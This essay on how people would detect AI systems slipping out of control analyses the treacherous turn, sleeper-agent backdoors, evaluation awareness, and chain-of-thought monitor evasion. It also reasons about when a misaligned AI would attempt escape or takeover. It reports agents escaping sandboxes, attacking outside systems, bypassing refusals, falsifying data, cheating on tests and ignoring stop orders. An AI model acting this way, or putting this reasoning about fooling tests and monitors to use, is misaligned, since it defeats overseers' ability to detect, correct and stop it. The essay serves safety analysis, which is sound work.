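*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), makes this argument through an imagined history. A driverless truck crashes into traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox. Its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent, so they release it, with disastrous results.

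Bostrom describes a scenario he calls the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it acts on its own goals without warning.

An AI could also behave well sincerely at first and become dangerous only as it grows more capable. Bostrom imagines one whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can interfere. A test for deception during the earlier period would have found nothing, because the AI was not yet pretending.

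In another variation, an AI malfunctions on purpose in some interesting or reassuring way. Its engineers shut it down, believe they have learned something and put more trust in the next system, which may have similar goals. This possibility makes incidents harder to interpret, because danger could remain hidden even when a failure is well understood. But the theory fits every possible incident, so no particular incident supports it. Nothing investigators found in 2026 suggests that an agent staged its failure.

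Bostrom's story identifies a real limit on safety testing. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is 70% likely to be sound, 20% likely to have a fault that each test has a 50% chance of exposing, and 10% likely to have a fault that it can hide from every test. If the model passes one test, the developer's confidence that it is sound should rise to about 78%. After ten passes it should be about 87.5%, and further passes would barely raise it. The probability of a hidden fault has also risen, from 10% to 12.5%, because the tests have almost ruled out the other kind of fault. To become more confident, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings. The same limit applies to the low rates of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests of its newest models.

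### Smoke without an alarm

Dangerous systems might also give signs that people fail to act on. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked eight groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

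Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look foolish by panicking, so each person stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be signs that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) was approaching, but no clear warning. Observers can always explain an impressive result by saying that the task was easier than people had thought. The victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion in 1997 was evidence of progress in AI, but it also showed that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. Even experts who are close to a breakthrough may not realise it. Wilbur Wright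 told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of powerful AI, not about misbehaviour, but his argument applies fairly well to the incidents of 2026. Each had a less alarming explanation, such as an open internet connection or an impossible exercise, and many of those explanations were partly right.

*If Anyone Builds It*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, extends the argument to escape attempts. They argue that if each attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, it will seem like old news. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster, because any AI that fails clumsily is much weaker than the kind they fear. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a biological weapon, the AI's developer might conclude that AI should be more intelligent so that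 it can recognise such tricks. They add that the world did not ban the riskiest research on viruses after the COVID-19 pandemic, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause.

Developers reacted to the Hugging Face attack more strongly than this account suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety of the model it released in September, lists stricter isolation, monitoring of all internal work in which Astra uses tools, and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. But OpenAI was responding to an attack by its own agents, and an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would have to persuade people without such a direct reason to act.

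### Training away the visible part

A system could become better at avoiding detection without deciding to. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent loses points in training whenever she finds an unapproved payment on the bank statement. It can avoid the penalty by no longer making such payments, or by making only those she is unlikely to notice. Training rewards both equally, because the penalty depends only on what she finds.

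A similar problem arises when a developer chooses between models. A developer might have 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are sound, 90 are openly reckless and ten misbehave only when nobody can see. If testing removes 95% of the reckless models and none of the secretive ones, the share of bad models falls from 10% to about 1.6%. But the secretive models' share of the bad ones rises from a tenth to more than two thirds.

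In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by training models to misbehave only when they saw a particular cue, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained a model on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without the cue, it seemed to learn to recognise the real cue more precisely, so it looked safer than it was. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the study does not show how often such behaviour arises naturally.

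An OpenAI experiment was closer to normal training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that cheated on programming tasks often wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat. When they penalised it for writing this, it eventually learned to leave out its intention but continued to cheat.

OpenAI's later tests give some reason to think that training can also change the cause of such behaviour. OpenAI built two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the training could not have targeted them. The first records whether an agent that meets a barrier, such as a message denying access, looks for a way round it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the second, another AI model refuses permission for an action. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra had apparently learned something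 more general than how to avoid particular penalties. However, in a simulation of work inside OpenAI, monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, though less often overall.

### Why some systems would move too early

Bostrom's story is most plausible if there is one AI that judges its own strength correctly. There are now many AI systems, and their abilities are very uneven. An agent might write excellent software but be a poor judge of how people will respond to an attack. METR found in spring 2026 that agents were weak at this sort of strategic judgement. Such an agent could easily think it was ready when it wasn't.

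The most overconfident system matters most because it acts first. Suppose 1,000 AI systems secretly want to seize power, and each would need ten years of preparation to have a good chance. Each makes its own estimate of the time it needs, and the estimates are normally distributed around ten years with a standard deviation of two. The lowest estimate will usually be about three and a half years, so the first attempt will come from a system with roughly a third of the preparation it needs. People would probably defeat it and be on their guard against the rest.

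The result depends on the number of systems and how independent they are. With three systems, the first attempt would come after about eight years on average. With 1,000, it would also take about eight years if nine tenths of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, such as the same training. A thousand copies of one model may therefore give little more warning than a few separate models.

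A system might also try to take control knowing that it will probably fail. Suppose it puts its chance of escaping and taking control at 1%, but expects its developer to replace it next month with a model that has different goals. It would have no chance if it waited, so it makes the attempt, gets part of the way and fails. Developers now release new models every few months, which shortens the time a misaligned model could wait before acting. A model that expects its successors to share its goals doesn't have this reason to hurry, because it can leave the attempt to them, as Bostrom's indifferent AI does.

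This reply faces good objections. The range of ability in which a system is strong enough to frighten people but weak enough to stop may be narrow, and systems could pass through it quickly, especially if AI research is speeding up. A system in that range might also recognise its position and wait. Early attempts could be so inept that people don't take them seriously. If developers respond to each attempt by training away only the behaviour they caught, they may still end up with systems that wait.

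Even so, if dangerous aims were common among many different models, a complete lack of warning signs would be surprising. The 2026 record includes many cases of agents pursuing tasks recklessly, but no known case of an agent clumsily trying to gain lasting power. This is some evidence that few of today's systems have such aims, but weaker evidence about systems that are much better at planning.

### Do models know when they are being tested?

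A system has to know when its developers are watching if it is to hide bad behaviour from them. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this kind of awareness, called evaluation awareness, had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Newer measurements are higher, though they use different methods. For OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research tested Astra in six simulated settings and found that its reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. The figure was 50.6% when Astra reasoned at its greatest length. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra's successor shows even more signs of evaluation awareness.

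Counting how often models write that they are being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they recognise a test, because they may not mention it. Anthropic has therefore also looked at models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's system found internal signs of evaluation awareness and connected them to a concrete choice. The figure was 32–36% for three slightly older models. Cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

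Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability more directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test record and one real one, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest would do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Anthropic's oldest model in the study was also from its smallest line, so part of that company's improvement may be due to size.

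An accuracy of 89% is far too low for a system that must never be caught. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it thinks it is unobserved, and mistakes a test for real use 5% of the time. In 100 independent tests, its developer would have a more than 99% chance of catching it at least once. If the model made that mistake only once in 10,000 tests, the chance would fall to about 1%. A cautious system could make mistakes that rarely today by acting only when it was almost certain that it was unobserved, but it would then miss most of its real opportunities.

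Knowing that it is being tested also does not necessarily make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. The models mentioned being under test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases but only 4.6–23.5% of the real ones. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

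Models behaved very differently depending on what they thought the test was for. They respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that this was being tested, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was whether they would resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen note that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

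These models looked worse in the test than in real use, so they were not hiding bad behaviour from their testers. But the first of those two results is less comforting, because models that knew what the researchers wanted were better at providing it. A model that usually guessed what researchers wanted would look safer in tests than one that didn't, even if both behaved the same way in real use.

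In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned, because Astra often recognised tests and Apollo had little time for the work.

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by simulating real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to AI agents and let each model continue from the same point. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Stated suspicion of a test therefore can't explain the improvement, though Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test without saying so.

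Astra also misbehaved where a perfectly careful schemer would not have. UK AISI gave it very difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have an internet connection. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. Either Astra does not always hide such behaviour from testers, or it thought that attacking a simulation was harmless.

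### Can people still read the reasoning?

A misaligned system would have to learn to hide its misalignment, and its first attempts should be poor enough for people to notice. Developers look for these attempts mainly in models' written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and it has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks it can do with little or no written reasoning. But UK AISI's tests suggest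 that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

Most of these results show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do, because OpenAI told it to hide. Unprompted, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, direct pressure on the chain of thought taught the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, but it does not yet know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. OpenAI warns that if later models decline as much, it would probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

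Google's Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring too when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, according to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. For now this offers some protection, since the most dangerous plans would also be hard tasks. In one example, Argon decided against cheating because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Taken literally, this is a reason to avoid getting caught, so it would not apply where nobody could find out, though it may only be an odd way of expressing a good rule.

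Investigators also need to be able to read an AI's reasoning after an incident. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said the agents' chains of thought were one of the only ways to piece together the Hugging Face attack. Without them, METR would have had the agents' actions and messages but far less evidence of why the agents acted.

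So researchers can see the early stages of concealment, at least as an ability. This supports the reply to Bostrom, because they noticed the change while models were still poor at hiding things and mostly hid things when asked to. But thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released only about two months after GPT-6 Astra, is better at evading monitoring in some tests, so people might have only a short time to see concealment developing.

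### What a clean record would be worth

Anyone who would become more concerned about loss of control after seeing incidents must become less concerned if none appear. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, a consequence of Bayes' rule. A person's present estimate of the risk must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

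Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is heading for loss of control. She expects serious incidents in the coming year with a probability of 70%, and would raise her estimate to 25% if they happened. If *x* is her estimate after a year without incidents, then:

20% = (70% × 25%) + (30% × *x*)

The first part is 17.5%, which leaves 2.5% for the second, so *x* is about 8%. Her estimate would fall much more after a year without incidents than it would rise after a year with them, because she already expected them.

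On these numbers, incidents are 87.5% likely if the danger is real and about 66% likely if it isn't. Suppose she now believes that some or all of the danger would come from systems that hide it. Her starting estimate is still 20%, but the same year is now weaker evidence.

| Her view of the danger | Estimate after incidents | Estimate after none |
|---|---|---|
| None of it is hidden | 25% | 8% |
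| Half is hidden, and looks exactly like safety | 23% | 15% |
| All of it is hidden, and looks exactly like safety | 20% | 20% |
| All of it is hidden, and makes incidents rarer than safety would (40% likely) | 13% | 30% |

In the second row, hidden danger makes a quiet year less than half as reassuring, but her estimate still falls. Almost three quarters of the remaining 15% would then come from systems that hide, so she should put more of her effort into finding them.

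Incidents and their absence cannot both be reasons for greater alarm. The third row is the only one where a lack of incidents provides no evidence about the risk, and in that row incidents provide none either. In the last row a clean record is a bad sign, so anyone who accepts that row must also treat the incidents of 2026 as good news.

*If Anyone Builds It* treats recent misbehaviour as a warning and argues that a superintelligence would give none. Both claims can be true because they concern different systems. But someone who takes today's incidents as evidence of danger should be at least slightly reassured if such systems stop causing them. Likewise, a company that dismisses this year's incidents as uninformative cannot present a lack of incidents in 2027 as evidence that its models are safe.

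## What would count as a decisive signal, and what should be done before one appears?

People judge evidence more fairly if they decide beforehand what it would mean. Before the bookkeeper gives her agent its bank login back, she could decide to end the trial if it makes one more unapproved payment, and to widen its access if it completes 500 jobs without one. Choosing such signals is harder for loss of control, because many events that sound alarming would change neither side's mind.

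### Three tests for a signal

A signal is decisive only if the rival views make different predictions about it, people can observe it, and it comes early enough for them to act on it.

One side expects more capable agents to evade human control whenever that helps them achieve their goals. The other expects misbehaviour to fade as developers write clearer instructions, limit access and improve training. Another break-in from a badly isolated test environment would be consistent with both views, so it would not show which is right.

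The strength of evidence a person needs depends on their initial estimate of the risk. Moving from 10% to 90% requires a likelihood ratio of 81, while moving from 0.1% to 90% requires about 9,000. A single incident is unlikely to be that informative, but the likelihood ratios of independent findings multiply, so two findings with a ratio of nine each would be enough to move someone from 10% to 90%.

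| Candidate signal | Do the views predict different things? | Can people observe it? | Is there time to act? | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources gathered for no assigned task | Yes, if the agent has finished or lost its task | Yes on the developer's own systems, less so elsewhere | Yes, while the amounts are small | OpenAI's agents took credentials and accounts, but for their exercises |
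| Concealment sustained across sessions | Partly, since training can also teach an agent to hide cheating | Only when it is done badly | Perhaps not, because skilled concealment delays discovery | An agent in AISI's test disguised its earlier activity |
| Continued operation after a clear order to stop | Yes, if the agent understood the order and had no conflicting one | Yes, and testers can repeat it | Yes, in a test | An agent went on deleting a user's emails despite repeated orders |
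| Coordination towards a goal nobody set | Yes | Yes, if people can read the messages | Perhaps, but groups of agents act fast | OpenAI's agents coordinated, but to pass a test |
| Recurrence after training aimed at the fault | Partly, since an incomplete fix is also an ordinary fault | Yes | Yes, before release | An experimental Anthropic model still misbehaved in some agent tasks after safety training |
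| Direct evidence of a stable hidden goal | Yes, more clearly than any other | Not reliably with today's tools | Yes, if the tools improve | None |

The most useful candidate is an agent that keeps running after being ordered to stop, because testers can create that situation on purpose instead of waiting for an accident. Suppose that on the worried view, agents will get round a clear order in 10% of tests where they easily could, and on the ordinary view, they will do so in 1%. If they did so in none of 100 tests, the result would favour the ordinary view by about 14,000 to 1. If they did so in six, it would favour the worried view by about 130 to 1. These figures assume that the agents don't recognise the tests and that the tests are independent, so a hundred copies of one scenario would provide much less evidence.

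The wording of such a test matters because people may interpret the same question differently. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, points out that they may read a question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?" according to what they already believe. A worried person imagines an AI holding off powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that only technically meets the definition. A good test would therefore record that the agent had received the order to shut down, that no other instruction contradicted it and that the setting looked real.

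*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a case that people could easily stretch a loose definition to cover. OpenAI had told one of its internal models to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour getting out of its sandbox to post them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It broke an explicit instruction, but nobody had told it to stop working, so the case would not count as continuing after an order to stop.

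The candidate signals are more informative together, because a bad habit from training is a much less plausible explanation when one agent shows several of them.

### Signals that should lower concern

If some results would raise concern, their opposites should lower it.

| Reassuring signal | Why it would count | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour keeps falling in fresh, unannounced tests while capability rises | The worried view expects greater ability to make misbehaviour more common or more successful | Models recognise the tests, or developers train on similar ones |
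| Agents obey orders to stop even when they could easily get round them | It shows that more than a technical barrier is holding them back | The agents have little reason to carry on |
| A fault stays away in unfamiliar settings after training | It suggests that developers removed the cause | The new settings resemble the training |
| Monitors quickly catch misbehaviour that testers stage in secret | It measures detection, the weak point in 2026 | The staged attempts are clumsier than a capable agent's would be |
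| Tools that reliably find hidden goals planted by researchers find none in a new model | It doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour | Natural goals look different from planted ones |

Falling rates would count as a decisive signal only if all the conditions in the first row were met. Capability has to rise, since a weak model may behave well only because it can't misbehave. The tests have to be fresh because a developer that has seen them may train its models to pass them. They should also be unannounced, so that nobody can switch on extra safeguards during the test. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models have shown promising early improvement on their developers' own tests. But outside testers would need to find the same improvement over several generations of models, preferably using real work that the models can't distinguish from a test.

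### The Institute for Security and Technology's levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have tried to turn warning signs into a public scale, using a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. They distinguish indicators, which are types of behaviour that would be worrying if they appeared, from indications, which are documented cases. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour.

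| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or signs becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
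| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm; or systems able to operate outside their limits and undermine safeguards |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and harm at scale; or a system successfully pursuing misaligned aims, with effects spreading through connected systems |

In February 2026 they declined to say which level the world had reached. On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at level 2. It reasoned that the agents had affected real systems and had acquired resources without authorisation in every case.

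The published conditions don't clearly support that placement. The institute found three indicators in AISI's worst case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation) and two in the Hugging Face attack. Two indicators in the same system are enough for level 3. Three in one case, together with the agent's attempt to disguise its activity, match part of the description of level 4, although it is unclear whether level 4 requires every item on its list. But all these agents were under test, which could support level 1. A government can't use the scale to decide when to act if the same incident can be read in four ways.

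The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) draws a clearer line between levels 3 and 4. In it, Ritika Verma, one of the scale's creators, explains that the difference is whether people can still reverse the situation. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, so by that standard its case falls below level 4. The scale combines two measurements, the number of worrying signs and the difficulty of regaining control, and an incident can rank high on one but low on the other. Apollo Research's three degrees have a similar weakness.

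Some of the indicators are also too broad to distinguish the rival views. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from AI coding assistants as the pursuit of an unintended goal, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-generated files, but people on both sides would expect this problem. The scale may also give its most serious warnings too late, since its creators accept that the systems may already be widely used by level 4.

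Even so, they published the scale before the summer's incidents, so anyone can check the placing against the definitions. The scale would be more useful if each level had an agreed response and conditions that two independent readers would apply in the same way. The February report leaves specific countermeasures to later publications.

### Does an order to stop take effect in time?

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, proposes a more practical standard. By this standard, accountable people have lost control of an operation if they can't prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's serious unauthorised actions within the time the operation allows, whatever caused them.

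In the article's example, an operator finds that a military logistics system is using unreliable data and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the suspension, but the system had already delegated part of the work to another agent, which keeps changing shipments through a separate service. By the time anyone notices, it is too late to cancel them safely.

The standard depends on a simple comparison:

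time to detect + decide + intervene + confirm < time before unacceptable harm

If those steps take 12, 10, 1 and 2 minutes, people need 25 minutes in total. That might be fast enough to stop agents like those at Hugging Face, which took hours to spread through its systems, but it would be too slow to stop the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. When agents can act faster than people can respond, people have to set limits in advance and enforce them through something the agent can't change.

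Eurasia Review distinguishes three findings. If evidence shows that a system exceeded its authority, there was a boundary violation. If evidence shows that people couldn't contain it in time, operational control failed. If the records are missing or unreliable, control is unverified. The article presents AISI's case as unauthorised activity that people then contained. Some other incidents seem to deserve a harsher judgement by this standard, because nobody at Anthropic interrupted its models while they were attacking outside systems, and OpenAI's agents copied private data before anyone shut them out.

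The test is easy to observe and can come early, but it doesn't distinguish the rival views, because a forgotten login and an agent determined to keep working could produce the same result. Passing it with a cooperative agent doesn't show that the controls would work against one trying to evade them, so people would have to play a hostile agent in some of the drills.

The article is much better as a guide to what to do now. It argues that when control is unverified, an organisation should reduce the system's permissions until it has evidence that it can enforce them. OpenAI did the opposite on 27 June by letting a test continue before anyone understood what the agents were doing.

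### What would change people's minds?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 sceptics and 11 worried specialists to search together for decisive signals. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting many kinds of events. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the wider effective altruism community had recommended the specialists.

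Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups discussed their arguments, and each could summarise the other's well. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. Despite the discussion, the sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

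They then asked how these estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. All the figures in the table are group medians.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
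| AI causes two events with large and increasing numbers of deaths | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 9% | 37% / 23.3% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on AI risk | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |

The METR question was one of the best the researchers found for bringing the groups together. If METR did find those abilities, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried, but a gap of about 24 percentage points would remain. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%. In spring 2026, METR stopped short of such a finding because it judged that agents couldn't yet withstand a serious effort to shut them down.

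Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Sceptics can therefore be open to evidence and still expect to see little that will change their estimate much.

The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and one of the worried group's best was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Following their judgement is reasonable if they know something new, but it can't provide a warning if everyone is waiting for everyone else to react, like the students in the smoke-filled room.

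Such stubbornness is not limited to debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with intellectual opponents said the work had changed somebody's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

In a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better forecasting questions by interviewing 21 specialists and three superforecasters about what events would change their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, then measured how much the answers to the most promising ones would shift the estimates of a group of superforecasters, who averaged 0.25%, and a group of specialists, who averaged 16.8%.

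| Event | Average multiple of superforecasters' estimates | Average multiple of specialists' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of their money, votes, travel, internet, housing or jobs | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, developers or specialists conclude after a costly incident that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
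| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 23.2 | Not asked |

Superforecasters cared more about concrete harm, whereas specialists also gave much weight to whether developers had aligned AI. The samples are tiny: at most eight superforecasters and usually four or five specialists answered each question. One superforecaster, whose forecast would rise from 0.1% to 10%, accounts for most of the 13.4 in the first row.

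The power-seeking question shows why a definition needs as much care as a forecast. Its summary counts hacking and infiltrating important systems as power-seeking, and requires developers to try to disable an AI costing more than $5 million. OpenAI deactivated its research model after the Hugging Face attack, so that event may already satisfy much of the wording. But METR found that the agents were trying to pass a test, whereas most people would take the question to be about a lasting pursuit of power.

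Both studies also ask about extinction or permanent collapse. A person can think these outcomes very unlikely and still expect serious losses of control. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' median estimates were 30% and 40%.

### Acting before the dispute is settled

People don't have to agree about the probability of a catastrophe before they agree on a precaution. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. But a large risk doesn't justify every measure against it. A precaution pays if:

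probability of harm removed × loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose that delaying a model's release by a month to improve its containment would cost £200 million, and that a serious accident would cost £50 billion. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an accident by at least 0.4 percentage points. If that chance is 2% and the delay would cut it by a quarter, the reduction is 0.5 points, which is worth £250 million. If the delay would cut it by only a tenth, the reduction is worth £100 million, which is less than the delay would cost.

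A warning sign can help a developer choose when to delay a release. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 releases would lead to an accident, and the sign appears before 80% of those and 10% of the other releases.

| Before release | Number of releases | Number that would lead to an accident | Chance of an accident | Value of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 114 | 16 | 14% | £1.75 billion |
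| No sign | 886 | 4 | 0.45% | £56 million |

The delay is worthwhile only when the sign appears, but then it is well worth it, even though 98 of the 114 alarms (86%) are false.

False alarms also make people stop listening. Acting on an alarm gains about £1.55 billion on average, after subtracting the cost of the delay. If repeated false alarms led managers to act on only one in ten, the average gain per alarm would fall to about £155 million. That loss of roughly £1.4 billion for every later alarm is seven times the cost of a single delay. People who want an alarm to work should therefore explain in advance that most alarms will be false, and ask for cheap measures when the signs are weak.

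The company and the public may also reach different answers. If the company would bear only a tenth of the £50 billion loss, a delay after an alarm would be worth about £175 million to it, less than the £200 million the delay would cost. It would therefore release the model, even though the public would be much better off if it waited. This is a reason for governments to set some of the rules, even if developers are honest and calculate correctly.

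No one knows these probabilities precisely. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability can hide this. If one side of a die has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star could be between one in six and four in six. Similarly, if the delay might remove anything from 0.05 to 2 percentage points of risk, it could be worth between £25 million and £1 billion. If it costs £200 million, the formula can't show whether it is worthwhile.

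Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to begin with precautions that would be worthwhile even if the risk is low, and with those that help show how large it is. Developers can check a test's isolation before it starts, monitor agents as they work, keep records that the agents can't alter and rehearse cancelling every permission an agent has passed on. They can also let agents give up on impossible tasks. All these measures would have helped in 2026 whether the incidents were precursors to loss of control or ordinary engineering failures, so developers don't need to settle that dispute before adopting them.

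More disruptive measures, such as long pauses, need stronger evidence or a good reason to think that waiting would allow irreversible harm. People can still prepare before such evidence appears by agreeing on which result would trigger a pause, who would have authority to order it and what evidence would end it.

### What developers did

Developers took some expensive precautions in 2026 without waiting for a decisive signal. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain. This was sensible, because a developer that trusts its evidence less should be more cautious even if nothing worse has happened. Anthropic also reported in its 31 August post that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

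On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

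OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This is probably the clearest case of a developer acting on a warning sign before release, when precautions are most useful.

These measures show that restraint is possible despite competition. However, each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition outsiders can't check. The pauses may have made particular systems safer, but there is little sign that they slowed the field. GPT-6.2 Astra followed soon after GPT-6 Astra, and METR found an acceleration at Anthropic.

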